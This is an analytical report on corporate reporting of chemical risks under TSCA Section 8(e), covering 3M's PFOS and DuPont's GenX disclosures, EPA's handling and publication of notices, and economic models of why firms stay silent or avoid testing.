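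EPA's judges and the Appeals Board also impose penalties without a jury. A firm charged under Section 8(e) could argue that its penalty, too, is meant to punish, and that hiding a known danger resembles fraudulent concealment. EPA could answer that the common law never required anyone to send toxicity studies to the government. It could cite a 1977 case that allowed employers to be fined under OSHA's system without a jury, because Congress had created new safety duties unlike those in the common law. *Jarkesy* did not overrule that case.

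EPA seems to have the better argument when a firm has simply filed a notice late. Fraud requires deception, but a firm can break Section 8(e) without deceiving or injuring anyone. EPA's advantage is smaller when the firm has deliberately misled the agency, which is also when EPA would want the largest penalty.

Losing this argument would hurt EPA more than it hurt the SEC, which could already seek penalties for fraud in federal court. TSCA lets EPA impose civil penalties through its own hearings but gives it no equivalent way to seek them before a jury. Court orders and criminal charges would still be available, but until Congress amended the act, EPA could not impose a civil penalty on a firm that insisted on a jury. A company in DuPont's position would then have much less reason to settle.

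## What EPA did with the reports it received: PFOS, GenX and public access

Section 8(e) helps only if EPA acts on the notices firms send. EPA's handling of two chemicals from the same family as PFOA had very different results. 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS two years after reporting the chemical in the blood of ordinary Americans. DuPont sent EPA 16 notices about GenX, its replacement for PFOA, but EPA did not publish a final toxicity assessment until eight years after the last notice.

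### PFOS in blood banks

PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonate) is a close chemical relative of PFOA. 3M was the only US manufacturer of the PFOS family of chemicals, which were used in Scotchgard stain repellents, food packaging and fire-fighting foam. The company told EPA that its production workers had such chemicals in their blood. According to Minnesota Public Radio (2005), it learned years later, in 1997, that the general blood supply also contained traces.

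On 15 May 1998, 3M reported to EPA that PFOS had been found in the blood of people who did not work with fluorochemicals. An outside laboratory had found it while checking a method for measuring PFOS. In pooled samples from blood banks in different parts of the country, the levels ranged from 9 to 56 parts per billion (ppb). Stored samples from 1969 and 1976 averaged 28 and 33 ppb, so people had carried PFOS in their blood for about thirty years. In its notice, a letter cited as *TSCA Section 8(e)* (1998), 3M argued that PFOS did not present a substantial risk because workers with much higher levels had shown no ill effects. It said it was filing as a precaution. It also sent a copy to Charles Auer, director of EPA's Chemical Control Division, and asked for a meeting.

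Rich Purdy, an environmental specialist at 3M, thought the notice left out the most important finding. Just before filing it, 3M had found PFOS in the blood of eaglets so young that they had eaten only fish their parents caught in remote lakes. PFOS had therefore spread far from any factory and was moving up the food chain. 3M told EPA only that a few animal samples had levels comparable to those in people. Purdy wrote in a letter that the eaglet finding was the kind of information Section 8(e) was meant to collect. Minnesota's attorney general later published the letter with other 3M documents.

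In *Rich Purdy's resignation*, Purdy (1999) e-mailed his managers that he would leave on 6 April 1999 because of how 3M had handled PFOS, and he sent the same e-mail to Auer and another EPA official. If 3M had not already explained the eaglet result to EPA, the agency learned of it from an employee about ten months after the notice. 3M's statement about animals was true, but EPA staff could not have seen from it why the result mattered. The Elementis ruling on what counts as "information" would make such an omission harder to defend today.

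In May 1999, 3M sent EPA results from more than 35 further batches of blood serum (Reich 1999, *TSCA 8(e) Supplemental Notice*). PFOS averaged 35 ppb. 3M also found PFOA, at an average of 3 ppb, and several related chemicals. The company again denied that there was a substantial risk.

The evidence of harm then became much stronger. In a study of two generations of rats, pups died after birth at a dose of 0.4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and at higher doses every first-generation pup died. 3M suggested that PFOS might kill the pups by disrupting cholesterol production just before birth, an effect limited to animals that bear litters. Auer (2000) replied in *Phaseout of PFOS*, an e-mail to officials in other countries, that such a mechanism would, if confirmed, raise concerns about people too. He wrote that PFOS seemed to combine persistence, accumulation in the body and toxicity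 "to an extraordinary degree".

Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, found the rat results less worrying because the harmful doses were many orders of magnitude above what people were likely to take in. EPA's preliminary assessment, which Auer described as very uncertain, was that the safety margin might be too small for workers and possibly the public. Comparing daily doses makes the margin look wider than it is, because PFOS has a half-life of about four years in people. Someone who takes in the same small amount every day eventually carries almost six years' worth (4 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 5.8).

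### Why 3M gave up PFOS

On 16 May 2000, two years after its first notice, 3M announced that it would phase out PFOS, mostly by the end of the year. 3M (2000) said the affected products made up about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, or roughly $320 million.

EPA could not realistically have forced this decision. To ban a chemical already on the market, it had to show an unreasonable risk and weigh the chemical's benefits, the available substitutes and the cost of a ban. EPA had spent nearly ten years compiling a 45,000-page record before it banned asbestos in 1989, and a federal appeals court struck down the ban in 1991. Auer wrote that regulating PFOS would have been "difficult and time consuming at best".

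EPA had also been slow to gather the evidence it would have needed. It did not ask 3M for all its unpublished fluorochemical studies until late March 2000, more than 22 months after the first notice. 3M began delivering them on 21 April and announced the phase-out less than four weeks later, before EPA had reviewed them.

3M attributed its decision to responsible environmental management. On the day of the announcement, EPA's head, Carol Browner, praised the company for "coming forward voluntarily". But two days later, the agency told a reporter that it had pressed 3M to act after the company's own tests showed a possible risk to health (Barboza 2000, *EPA says it pressured 3M over Scotchgard chemical*).

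Higgins concluded that 3M mainly wanted to do the right thing, and that fear of lawsuits played a smaller part. He relied on telephone interviews with a 3M spokesman, an EPA official and a former lawyer at an environmental group, and on 3M's good reputation at the time. He gave particular weight to 3M's decision to approach EPA before the law required it. Purdy's letter weakens that argument, as does the penalty that 3M paid three years after Higgins wrote, for late reports.

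Higgins also pointed out that EPA could apply pressure without a ban. If it publicly called PFOS persistent, accumulating and toxic, customers would hear the same words that officials used about PCBs and DDT, and would learn that the chemical was in their carpets and microwave popcorn bags. EPA could make that statement credibly only because 3M had sent it the data. This explains how EPA could have influenced the decision, as it claimed, despite its weak legal powers.

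The notices therefore probably contributed to the phase-out, but were not the main cause. 3M had begun its research because of the blood results, and it would have known about the dead rat pups whether or not it had to report anything. But without the notices, EPA might not have begun talks with 3M in 1998, and the company could have studied the problem privately for longer. The phase-out was also easier because giving up PFOS cost 3M only 2% of its sales.

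EPA then issued rules that strictly limited the use of some 270 chemicals related to PFOS. It did not have to prove an unreasonable risk to do so, because the rules treated a return to the market as a "significant new use", which a firm must report to EPA in advance. Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016), in *Toxic Substances*, a history by former EPA managers, wrote that the PFOS notices had brought perfluorinated chemicals to the agency's attention. Auer was describing his own division's work, but the dates support his account.

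### 3M's late reports and the penalty of 2006

In June 1999, between the first notice and the phase-out, 3M agreed with EPA to audit its own compliance with TSCA. It would pay for late Section 8(e) reports at the 1991 audit programme's rates of $15,000 for a human study and $6,000 for any other. The audit lasted until November 2005. The table summarises the results from EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order*.

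| When 3M submitted them under Section 8(e) | Studies | What 3M had searched |
|---|---|---|
| August 2000 | 31 | The first 600 or so fluorochemical studies EPA had asked for |
| June 2001 | 3 | A further 700 fluorochemical studies |
| May 2003 | 26 | Longer-term toxicity studies done since January 1992 |
| 2004–2005 | 174 | Other studies since 1992, and tests of commercial mixtures |

Five of these 234 studies involved human data and 229 did not, so the penalty for all 234 was $1,449,000. Penalties for ten breaches of the rules on new chemicals brought the total to $1,521,983. 3M paid well over the 1991 cap of $1 million, but only about $6,200 a study, compared with about $58,000 a study in DuPont's 2010 settlement.

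EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006) stressed that 3M had disclosed everything voluntarily and that the audit had produced valuable information. EPA did not check whether the law had required 3M to report any of the 234 studies, and 3M did not admit that any of them were reportable. Some may not have been, since the fixed penalties encouraged firms to include doubtful studies, as in 1991.

EPA received the 34 fluorochemical studies because it asked for them in 2000. 3M first sent them as voluntary "For Your Information" submissions and later had EPA move them to the Section 8(e) file. The 1998 notice was therefore useful mainly because it led EPA to ask for more. The later results also reflect poorly on the 1991 amnesty, because 3M took part in it, as DuPont did, and then accumulated a new set of unreported studies.

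### GenX, the replacement for PFOA

GenX is DuPont's trade name for the technology it developed to replace PFOA in making Teflon and similar plastics. People also use the name for two related chemicals in the process, HFPO dimer acid and its ammonium salt. Between 2006 and 2013, DuPont sent EPA 16 notices about GenX, reporting cancer and reproductive problems in laboratory animals. Truthout's *New Teflon Toxin Causes Cancer in Lab Animals* reports that the company promoted GenX during this period as having a "more favorable toxicological profile" than PFOA. The animal results do not necessarily contradict that claim, because a chemical can be less toxic than PFOA and still cause cancer in rats.

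EPA had more power over GenX than over PFOS because GenX was new. DuPont had to notify the agency before making the two GenX chemicals commercially, and it did so in 2008. EPA's *GenX Chemicals Studies* describes the consent order that followed in 2009. The order controlled workers' exposure and releases to the environment, and required DuPont to test the chemicals, including for cancer and reproductive effects in animals. Some of DuPont's later notices may have reported the results of these tests.

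The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) is harsher, reporting that EPA seemed unaware of the GenX studies in its own public database and had taken no action to protect health. The article overlooks the 2009 order, but EPA signed that order before it had received all the notices, and there is little sign that the later notices led it to do more. An EPA employee told The Intercept that many notices "do just get filed away".

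Scientists outside EPA's chemicals programme then found GenX in North Carolina's Cape Fear River. DuPont's successor Chemours made GenX at a plant near Fayetteville, upstream of several public water intakes. The Intercept reported that more than a million people had GenX in their drinking water.

On 25 October 2021 EPA published its final assessment of the two GenX chemicals, which found both very toxic. The assessment relied largely on the studies DuPont had submitted under Section 8(e), the oldest of which EPA had held for more than fifteen years. It also used a March 2021 notice from Chemours reporting one of the chemicals in about 80% of blood samples from workers at a plant outside the United States. E&E News' *EPA’s failure to disclose chemical health risks draws ire* noted that EPA did not explain why the assessment had taken so long.

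EPA could hardly have written the assessment without DuPont's notices, but they did not serve as an early warning. GenX was probably not an isolated case. In 2019 The Intercept found notices in EPA's database about 40 other new PFAS, reporting effects in animals such as convulsions, bleeding in the lungs and kidney cancer. EPA had allowed all 40 onto the market.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | PFOS | GenX |
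|---|---|---|
| What the early notices showed | The chemical in the general public's blood | Cancer and reproductive effects in animals |
| EPA's legal power | Weak, because PFOS was already on the market | Stronger, because GenX was new |
| The firm's response | Offered a meeting, paid for research and withdrew the product | Kept GenX in production |
| What the firm would lose by stopping | About 2% of sales | Its replacement for PFOA |
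| Time from first notice to the main result | Two years, to the phase-out | Fifteen years, to a toxicity assessment |

The type of data probably mattered more than EPA's legal powers, which do not explain why it achieved more with PFOS, the chemical it could barely regulate. A chemical that turns up in blood banks across the country is plainly a public concern, whereas a tumour in a rat is one of hundreds of similar findings that EPA receives each year. The notices about GenX became urgent only when the chemical turned up in drinking water.

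The firms' willingness to act was at least as important. 3M wrote to a senior official by name and asked to meet him, while there is no sign that DuPont did the same for GenX. DuPont also had much more to lose. It had committed in 2006 to work towards eliminating PFOA, and without GenX as a replacement it would have had no obvious way to make some of its most profitable plastics.

Publicity seems to have affected the two companies differently. 3M had reason to act before its customers learned what was in their blood. Chemours faced public pressure only after GenX was in the water. The animal studies were in a public database, but posting a study online is evidently not enough to bring it to public attention.

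EPA's limited staff may also have slowed its response to GenX, but two cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributed. If 3M had depended on PFOS as heavily as DuPont depended on its fluoropolymers, the 1998 notice might have led to a decade of dispute over cholesterol changes in rats.

### What happens to a notice now

Firms now submit most notices online and tag them with standard index terms. EPA staff then screen each notice to decide whether it needs closer review and who else should see it. EPA says these screening-level evaluations "are not risk assessments". The screener looks only at the data in the notice, not at other studies of the same chemical or how many people are exposed to it.

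EPA screens submissions quickly. It estimates that it spends 3,963 hours a year on Section 8(e) notices and voluntary submissions, or about seven hours for each of the 557 it expects. Firms spend about fifty hours on each one they send. Seven hours should be enough to notice an alarming result and forward it, but not to judge what it means for public health. Whether anyone makes that judgment depends on another office taking up the notice.

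For several years this second step often did not happen. EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 submissions awaiting "review and routing". That is more than five years' worth at the recent rate of about 550 initial notices a year, although the backlog probably included follow-up reports too. Staff flagged 920 of the submissions, about three in ten, as high interest and sent them to other parts of the agency.

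The announcement seems inconsistent with EPA's position in 2021, when a spokesperson insisted that staff promptly reviewed every notice, after two EPA scientists told The Intercept that notices were going into a "black hole". EPA may have been counting a first screening on arrival as the review. But a notice that nobody has forwarded is almost useless to someone assessing the chemical elsewhere in the agency.

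About 65 contacts across EPA now receive alerts about new notices, and an automated system e-mails staff each week about those relevant to their work. This is a sensible fix, but EPA has not reported whether any of the 920 flagged notices changed a decision, which would be a better measure of its success than the number forwarded.

### Three years without publication

EPA also posts notices in ChemView, its public chemicals database, after removing anything confidential. According to The Intercept, it posted 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018, but only one between the start of 2019 and November 2021, although it received at least 1,240 in that period. The reported harms included cancer in people and animals, brain damage and eye corrosion.

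EPA said it stopped posting the notices because it lacked the staff and contractors for what it called "a very manual process". More specifically, it said that the employee who updated the website had retired and that the law did not require it to keep the site up to date. Anyone who wanted to read the notices had to visit EPA's headquarters in Washington, according to SEJ's *EPA Stops Posting 'Critically Important' Data on Chemical Risks*. This frustrated both businesses and campaigners, who use the notices to decide which chemicals are safe to handle or buy.

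In 2019 EPA moved some of the staff who posted notices to an online tool that lets companies follow their new chemicals through the approval process. EPA employees called it the "pizza tracker". The agency denied diverting money specifically from one project to the other, but acknowledged giving the tool priority. That choice is enough to explain the lapse in posting. Eve Gartner, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, suspected that chemical companies had lobbied EPA to stop posting the notices, but The Intercept cites no direct evidence of this.

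EPA scientists had trouble finding the notices too. Two told The Intercept that the agency had put the notices only in an internal system that was hard to search, not in the databases that risk assessors normally used. One thought there was "a very good chance" that some assessments had reached the wrong conclusion as a result. EPA admitted that the system could be cumbersome but said that its assessments routinely used all submitted studies. Neither the scientists nor EPA identified a specific assessment that had gone wrong.

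In November 2021, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents government whistleblowers, requested the notices and EPA's internal policies on using them under the Freedom of Information Act. EPA did not give a final answer, so PEER sued on 4 January 2022 (PEER, 2022). By 26 January, EPA had begun posting the missing notices, and PEER now put their number at more than 1,300. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Resumes Posting Chemical Risk Data to Agency Website* (2022) reported on 3 February that hundreds were available.

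EPA (2022) reported in November that it had posted more than 3,300 records from January 2019 to December 2021. The backlog was larger than the early counts suggested, perhaps because one notice can produce several records, including supplements. EPA promised to try to post new notices within a week of receiving them, and non-confidential ones now go into ChemView automatically.

In November, EPA attributed the problem to a lack of resources, but it started to fix it within weeks of the lawsuit, which suggests that it could have resumed posting much earlier. A legal duty to publish notices by a fixed date would have given outsiders a simpler way to enforce publication than requesting records and then suing. Such a duty would also have made it harder for EPA to leave the task to one employee.

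### How a firm can hide a chemical's name

A notice in ChemView may not identify the chemical, because a firm can claim the name as confidential business information, as DuPont did for the three rat studies in its 2005 settlement. The public copy then gives only a generic name that describes the type of substance, though EPA staff can see the real name.

Suppose a firm reports that a "fluorinated ether" causes liver tumours in rats. That name is too general to be of much practical use to the public. A worker cannot tell whether her plant uses the chemical. A water company cannot test for it, because a laboratory needs to know which molecule to look for. Other scientists cannot compare the finding with their own.

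Companies have a legitimate reason to hide some chemical names, since a competitor who learns which chemical a firm is testing may learn how its product works. But firms can abuse this protection, and The Intercept reports that for decades they routinely claimed much of their notices as confidential. In 2010 EPA announced that it would review such claims and publish the names where the claims were not legitimate. The industry objected that this would violate its intellectual property rights.

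The law protects health and safety studies less than other business information. A federal court in Washington noted that EPA could not withhold such studies entirely as confidential business information when someone requests them, though other exemptions might apply, according to the law-firm alert *US District Court in DC Breaks New Ground for TSCA Transparency*. This does not settle whether the company must reveal the name, because EPA can release a study's results without it.

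Since 2023 firms have had to file confidentiality claims electronically and supply a version of the notice that EPA can publish. Claims made since Congress amended TSCA in June 2016 expire after ten years unless a firm renews them, though that is still a long time for someone working with the chemical now. Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026* (2026) expected the first of these claims to expire in 2026, and EPA to warn firms in advance where it had their contact details.

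### The benefits EPA claims

EPA argues that Section 8(e) does good even when the agency itself takes no action, because firms respond to their own findings. It lists five kinds of response that companies have told it about:

- warning workers, customers and others;
- revising labels and safety data sheets;
- changing how they make, process or handle the chemical;
- stopping production or use, temporarily or permanently;
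- starting further studies of toxicity or exposure.

In its 2026 paperwork filing, EPA writes that "many companies" have reported such steps, but it does not say how many, name an example or explain how it checked. The companies also have an interest in appearing responsible.

EPA's list also does not show that the duty to report caused these changes. A firm that discovers its solvent causes tumours has other reasons to change the label, including its obligations to workers and the risk of being sued. The effect of Section 8(e) includes only changes the firm would not have made otherwise. That effect may be considerable, since a manager who knows that EPA will read a study has more reason to act on it, but the list does not measure it.

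PFOS is the best documented example of a firm stopping production after sending a notice, though the notice was only one cause. DuPont's GenX notices led to a useful assessment, but it came much too late for the people drinking the water. Auer and colleagues also credit EPA's use of the notices with helping to persuade chemical companies that they were responsible for managing their products' risks. They had run the programme, so they knew it well but may have been biased in its favour, and they offer no measurements.

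EPA may be making less use of the notices than it could. When EPA sought comments in 2025, the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, urged the agency to use the notices when deciding how to control the risks of new chemicals. EPA replied that it had "historically conducted this type of analysis" and planned to continue in the near future, which suggests the work had lapsed.

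EPA could test its claims fairly cheaply by taking a random sample of, say, 200 notices from the past ten years, asking each firm what it changed and when, and requesting the old and new labels or process records as proof. It could also trace which notices its own staff cited in a later assessment or rule. A sample that size would show whether firms and EPA acted on most notices or only a few.

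## Why a firm may gain by staying silent or by not testing

A firm with an adverse finding can report it and accept the consequences now, or keep quiet and risk a larger bill later. If the firm considers only money, silence pays when:

C > p × S ÷ (1 + r)^t

- C is the cost of reporting, including lost sales, new controls and any lawsuits that the notice sets off.
- p is the probability that someone discovers the silence.
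- S is the penalty and liability the firm would then pay, beyond what it would have paid if it had reported.
- r is the discount rate, meaning the yearly return the firm could earn on the money in the meantime.
- t is the number of years before the firm has to pay.

Suppose reporting a risk would cost a firm $20 million, while staying silent would carry a 30% chance of being discovered and having to pay $200 million. If discovery and payment came immediately, silence would cost an average of $60 million, so reporting would cost less. If they came twenty years later, at a discount rate of 8%, the firm could cover the $200 million by investing about $43 million today. Silence would then cost an average of about $13 million in today's money, which is less than the cost of reporting. Silence becomes the less expensive choice once the delay exceeds about 14 years.

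The fine for silence grows daily, which for a while more than offsets the firm's gain from paying later. At the pre-1997 maximum of $25,000 a day, discounted at 8% a year to the day of the finding, the fine's value peaks at about $44 million after thirteen years of silence. It then falls to $39 million after twenty years and $17 million after forty.

### What DuPont stood to gain in 1984

Shapira and Zingales made a similar calculation for DuPont's 1984 decision to keep using PFOA without reducing emissions. They took the costs from DuPont's memo of the meeting and also drew on trial transcripts, interviews and press coverage. According to the memo, replacing PFOA would have put $100–200 million of profit a year at risk. DuPont could instead have built an incinerator to destroy waste PFOA, which would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. In a 2017 working paper, Shapira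 and Zingales also listed reducing production as an option.

| Item | Value in 1984 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA | $760 million to $1.5 billion | Use continues until 2013; discount rate of 17.1% |
| Harm to local people's health | $369 million | Six diseases among 70,000 residents; 5.6% after inflation |
| Incinerator | $18.8 million | 5.6% after inflation |
| DuPont's later payments | About $100 million | Payments up to 2017; 9.8% |

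The later payments came to about $1.14 billion, including $350 million for a health study and medical monitoring. Even executives who foresaw all of these payments would have expected the incinerator to save money only if they thought DuPont had more than a 19% chance of having to pay (18.8 ÷ 100). The incinerator was clearly worth building for society, because even if the harm to health were only a tenth of the estimate, it would still be about twice the incinerator's cost.

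DuPont's payments were worth only about $100 million in 1984 mainly because they came so late. If every payment had come ten years earlier, the total would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the break-even probability would have been 7.4%. For payments twenty years earlier, Shapira and Zingales give $746 million and 2.5%, but at their own 9.8% discount rate the figures are about $649 million and 2.9%. They also equate $1 billion paid in 2017 with $100 million in 1984, though at that rate it would be worth only $46 million. The $100 million total is still about right, because about two-thirds of it comes from payments DuPont made in 2005.

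### How reliable the 19% figure is

The break-even probability moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to one assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| The incinerator runs for 29 years, not for ever | 15% |
| The interest rate is 13.5%, the ten-year government rate in May 1984 | 27% |
| The incinerator prevents only half of the later payments | 38% |
| The 2023 and 2025 PFAS settlements count in full | 11% |

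The 38% case matters because DuPont had been releasing PFOA since 1951. An incinerator built in 1984 could not have removed what was already in the wells, so DuPont would probably have owed something even if it had built one. The last row overstates DuPont's PFOA costs, since those settlements also cover other chemicals and companies. Shapira and Zingales also left out damage to DuPont's reputation. Including it would lower the break-even probability.

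All these figures are high enough for pollution to have paid if the executives thought discovery very unlikely. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that they cannot confirm what the executives thought. They argue that DuPont had to pay only because of four pieces of bad luck:

- Bilott, an experienced defender of chemical companies, took a case against one.
- He obtained candid e-mails from a time when even company lawyers did not realise that a court might read them.
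- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to toxic substances to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The residents' lawyers used settlement money to pay people $400 each to join a health study, and about 65,000 did.

If each event had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 6%. This understates the risk DuPont faced, because a worried employee or a different lawsuit might also have exposed the company. The events were also not independent, since Bilott was involved in most of them. And the health study affected how much DuPont paid more than whether anyone found out.

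Shapira and Zingales report that the 1991 amnesty brought in 11,000 reports, four times as many as companies had sent in the previous fifteen years. A chemical company in 1984 could therefore reasonably expect to keep a finding to itself.

It is also somewhat unclear how large a bill the executives expected. Shapira and Zingales quote DuPont insiders calling PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", but they date the quotation to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the quotation is weak evidence of what the executives expected in 1984.

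### Polluting and staying silent are different choices

The 19% figure applies to the choice between polluting and building an incinerator. Under Section 8(e), DuPont's choice was between reporting and staying silent, and the financial case for silence was probably stronger. DuPont stood to lose about $1.1 billion, the middle of the range for PFOA profits, if EPA stopped it from using the chemical. A notice that raised the chance of that by only five percentage points would cost DuPont $55 million on average. Even if reporting would have avoided all the later payments, silence would then be cheaper unless the chance of having to make them was above 55%.

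The penalty for not reporting was far too small to change this. Discounted at 9.8% a year, the $16.5 million settlement of 2005 was worth about $2.3 million in 1984, an eighth of the incinerator's cost. Even the theoretical maximum penalty of $183.8 million for the 1981 blood results would have been worth only about $26 million, and the lawsuits were a larger threat.

### Why lawsuits, regulation and reputation failed together

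A polluter normally has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and its reputation. These threats have different weaknesses, so one may work when another fails. Shapira and Zingales argue that all three failed in the case of PFOA because they depended on the same information, which DuPont controlled.

Residents could not sue over a chemical they had never heard of, and DuPont took care to keep them from learning about PFOA. A company lawyer ran workshops on what not to write down about the chemical. When executives received a memo on its effects in 1994, they had to return their numbered copies for shredding. After the documents came out, motions, appeals and other delays helped put off the largest payment until 2017.

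EPA was no better informed. PFOA was already in use when TSCA took effect, so EPA could not order tests or restrict it without evidence of risk, which usually had to come from the manufacturer. Shapira and Zingales also blame staff moving between DuPont and its regulators. The West Virginia official who signed the state's first PFOA agreement with DuPont later joined the consultancy that DuPont hired to carry it out.

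The threat of a damaged reputation is a deterrent only if the public learns what happened while the people responsible still have careers to lose. By 2003, when the national press began covering the story, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired, and the coverage did not connect the other ten with PFOA. Local newspapers had little reason to investigate earlier, because DuPont was a major employer and advertiser.

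This explanation fits the evidence well, although one unusually well-documented case cannot show how often companies profit from silence. The explanation also suggests that higher penalties alone could backfire, since a company with more to lose has more reason to avoid creating evidence. In 1991 DuPont's executives refused their scientists' request for money to study the effects of PFOA exposure further, deciding to "do the study after we are sued".

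### How a duty to report can discourage testing

Section 8(e) does not require testing, so a firm can choose not to look for risks that it would have to report. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) built an economic model of this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, firms do not know how harmful their products are but can pay to find out. Buyers bear the harm and cannot tell whether a silent firm has tested its product.

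When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and hide bad ones. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of silent firms, because many of them have not tested. Testing is therefore worth more to a firm than it would be under mandatory disclosure, because the firm can hide a bad result and use a good one to escape suspicion.

Suppose seven firms each make a different product at no cost. Each has 100 possible buyers, of whom 30 value the product at $12 and 70 at $6. Each product does either $2 or $14 of harm to each buyer, with equal probability, so the average harm is $8. A test that reveals the harm costs $100 for two of the firms and $200 for the other five.

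Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that has not tested can sell only to the 30 keen buyers, who pay $4 each ($12 − $8), or $120 in total. If it tests and the harm is $2, all 100 buyers pay $4, or $400 in total. If the harm is $14, nobody buys. Testing brings in $200 on average, only $80 more than not testing, so no firm pays for a test.

Under voluntary disclosure, the two firms with cheaper tests run them. On average, one gets a good result and publishes it, while the other gets a bad result and stays silent. The five untested firms are also silent. The average harm from the six silent firms' products is $9, so keen buyers pay $3 each and each silent firm earns $90. A firm that tests has an equal chance of earning $400 or $90, an average of $245 before paying for the test. That is $155 more than an untested firm earns, so a $100 test is worth buying but a $200 test is not.

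The table gives the total benefit to society, which is the value to buyers minus the harm and the cost of testing.

| Rule | Firms that test | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure, no duty to test | None | $840 |
| Voluntary disclosure | Two | $920 |
| Mandatory disclosure, and the two cheaper tests compulsory | Two | $980 |
| Mandatory disclosure, and all tests compulsory | Seven | $830 |

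Voluntary disclosure beats mandatory disclosure here because it gets two products tested, even though one firm hides a bad result. If the two cheaper tests cost $50 each, those firms would test under either rule, and mandatory disclosure would be better ($1,080 versus $1,020). Polinsky and Shavell likewise found that either rule can be better. They noted that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also make disclosure mandatory. Perfect regulation is difficult, as the last row shows, because a regulator that does not know which tests are worth their cost may order too many.

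The model is a weaker argument against Section 8(e) when the risk is pollution, because its case for voluntary disclosure depends on firms using good results to win customers. The people who drank PFOA in their water were not the plant's customers, so evidence that the water was safe would not have sold more Teflon. Voluntary disclosure therefore loses much of its advantage, although a duty to report can still discourage a firm from testing.

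How much a duty to report discourages testing also depends on enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the government might find out whether a firm holds information. If a firm can safely ignore the duty, it has little effect on the firm's decision to test. Stricter enforcement could therefore lead firms to report more existing studies but conduct fewer new ones.

Polinsky and Shavell also found that the choice of disclosure rule doesn't matter under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, and the firm wants to know the risk because it will have to pay. DuPont's neighbours had no assurance of compensation, and decades later they had to prove that PFOA had made them ill.

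### Why ignorance is often the safer choice

Wagner (2004) argued in *Commons Ignorance* that environmental law makes this problem worse. Regulators usually need evidence of harm before they can act, and a company that supplies it can expect fines and restrictions. As a result, by 1984 more than 38,000 toxic substances in commerce, about 80% of the total, had no toxicity tests. In the late 1990s, even the chemical industry's trade association found that a third of the chemicals produced in the largest volumes lacked basic safety data.

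Wagner built on earlier work by Mary Lyndon, another law professor, which explained why the market does not correct this. Long-term safety studies are expensive, and a good result shows only that a chemical did not cause certain effects under certain conditions. A bad result is much harder to dismiss. Customers are unlikely to pay more for a product because it did not cause cancer in rats, and if a good result does have commercial value, competitors selling the same chemical can use it for free.

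Lawsuits make testing riskier for a company because an injured person usually has to prove what caused the injury, and the company's own research may provide that proof. Wagner gives the example of Johnson & Johnson, which received 150 complaints of the more serious kind about its tampons between 1975 and 1980. A California court found that the company had still not studied whether tampons were linked to vaginal infection by the time of a later trial. By then, government researchers had traced toxic shock syndrome to bacteria that thrived when women used tampons.

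### Why firms test anyway

Firms sometimes have good reason to test. They need to know how to protect their workers, and regulators require tests for some products. EPA therefore still receives about 550 notices a year, mostly from toxicity tests.

Wagner identified several situations in which a company can gain from testing. EPA generally assumes that even a tiny dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, so further research can only improve a company's position. This gave the industry a reason to fund studies of how chemicals cause cancer, including work on chloroform that supported a less strict limit. Companies may also test to reassure angry neighbours, or because their managers think it is right.

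A firm can also lose money by not testing. Merrell Dow did few safety studies on its morning-sickness drug Bendectin, and none could refute early claims that the drug caused birth defects. After juries found against the company, it paid for more research, and the evidence eventually suggested that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if at all. Earlier studies might have spared the company much of the litigation.

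A duty to report therefore probably deters follow-up studies after a first sign of harm more than it deters routine tests. By then the firm has reason to expect more bad results, and a new study could turn a doubtful finding into one it clearly must report. DuPont's conduct fits this pattern. It tested rats and workers' blood, but it shelved the pregnancy study in 1981 and refused to fund further research ten years later.

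### What could change the calculation

Compulsory testing, which EPA ordered for GenX, most directly addresses ignorance, but regulators have to decide in advance what to test for. Polinsky and Shavell point out that bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Even drug companies, which have to do far more testing than chemical companies, miss important dangers. Wagner cites research finding that 20% of new drugs turned out within 25 years to have serious side effects that were unknown or undisclosed at approval.

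Shapira and Zingales would make testing a condition of using chemicals that do not break down, because the damage is hard to reverse. This seems a sensible place to start, although they acknowledge that Europe's more cautious approach has not yet controlled PFAS effectively.

Lower penalties for self-reporting give firms a reason to report their own violations. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the basic theory in the 1990s. Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of paying a $1 million fine, which averages out to $200,000. It will report itself if the fine for doing so is slightly less than that. Breaking the law still costs the firm almost as much, so deterrence hardly weakens, and the regulator does not have to investigate.

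The evidence for such discounts is mixed. In 1995 EPA offered to waive the punitive part of a fine if a firm found a violation through systematic audits, disclosed it promptly and corrected it. About 670 organisations had used the policy by October 1999. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared these cases with EPA's ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations but 17% of the others. In one batch of 600 violations, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had not told local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

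A reporting failure can be serious, as DuPont's silence about PFOA was. Pfaff and colleagues therefore also compared the fines EPA proposed before any discount, which again suggested that the self-disclosed violations were less serious. This is partly because the policy excluded violations that might cause serious harm. A discount on the fine also does nothing to reduce lost sales or lawsuits, which were most of what DuPont had to fear.

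If firms were liable for what they should have known, ignorance would be less useful as a defence. Section 8(e) already covers what a prudent firm would know, but EPA does not say what tests such a firm would run. Courts could go further by requiring a firm that failed to test its product to prove that the product did not cause the injury. Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that leaving the whole burden of proof on injured people discourages long-term research.

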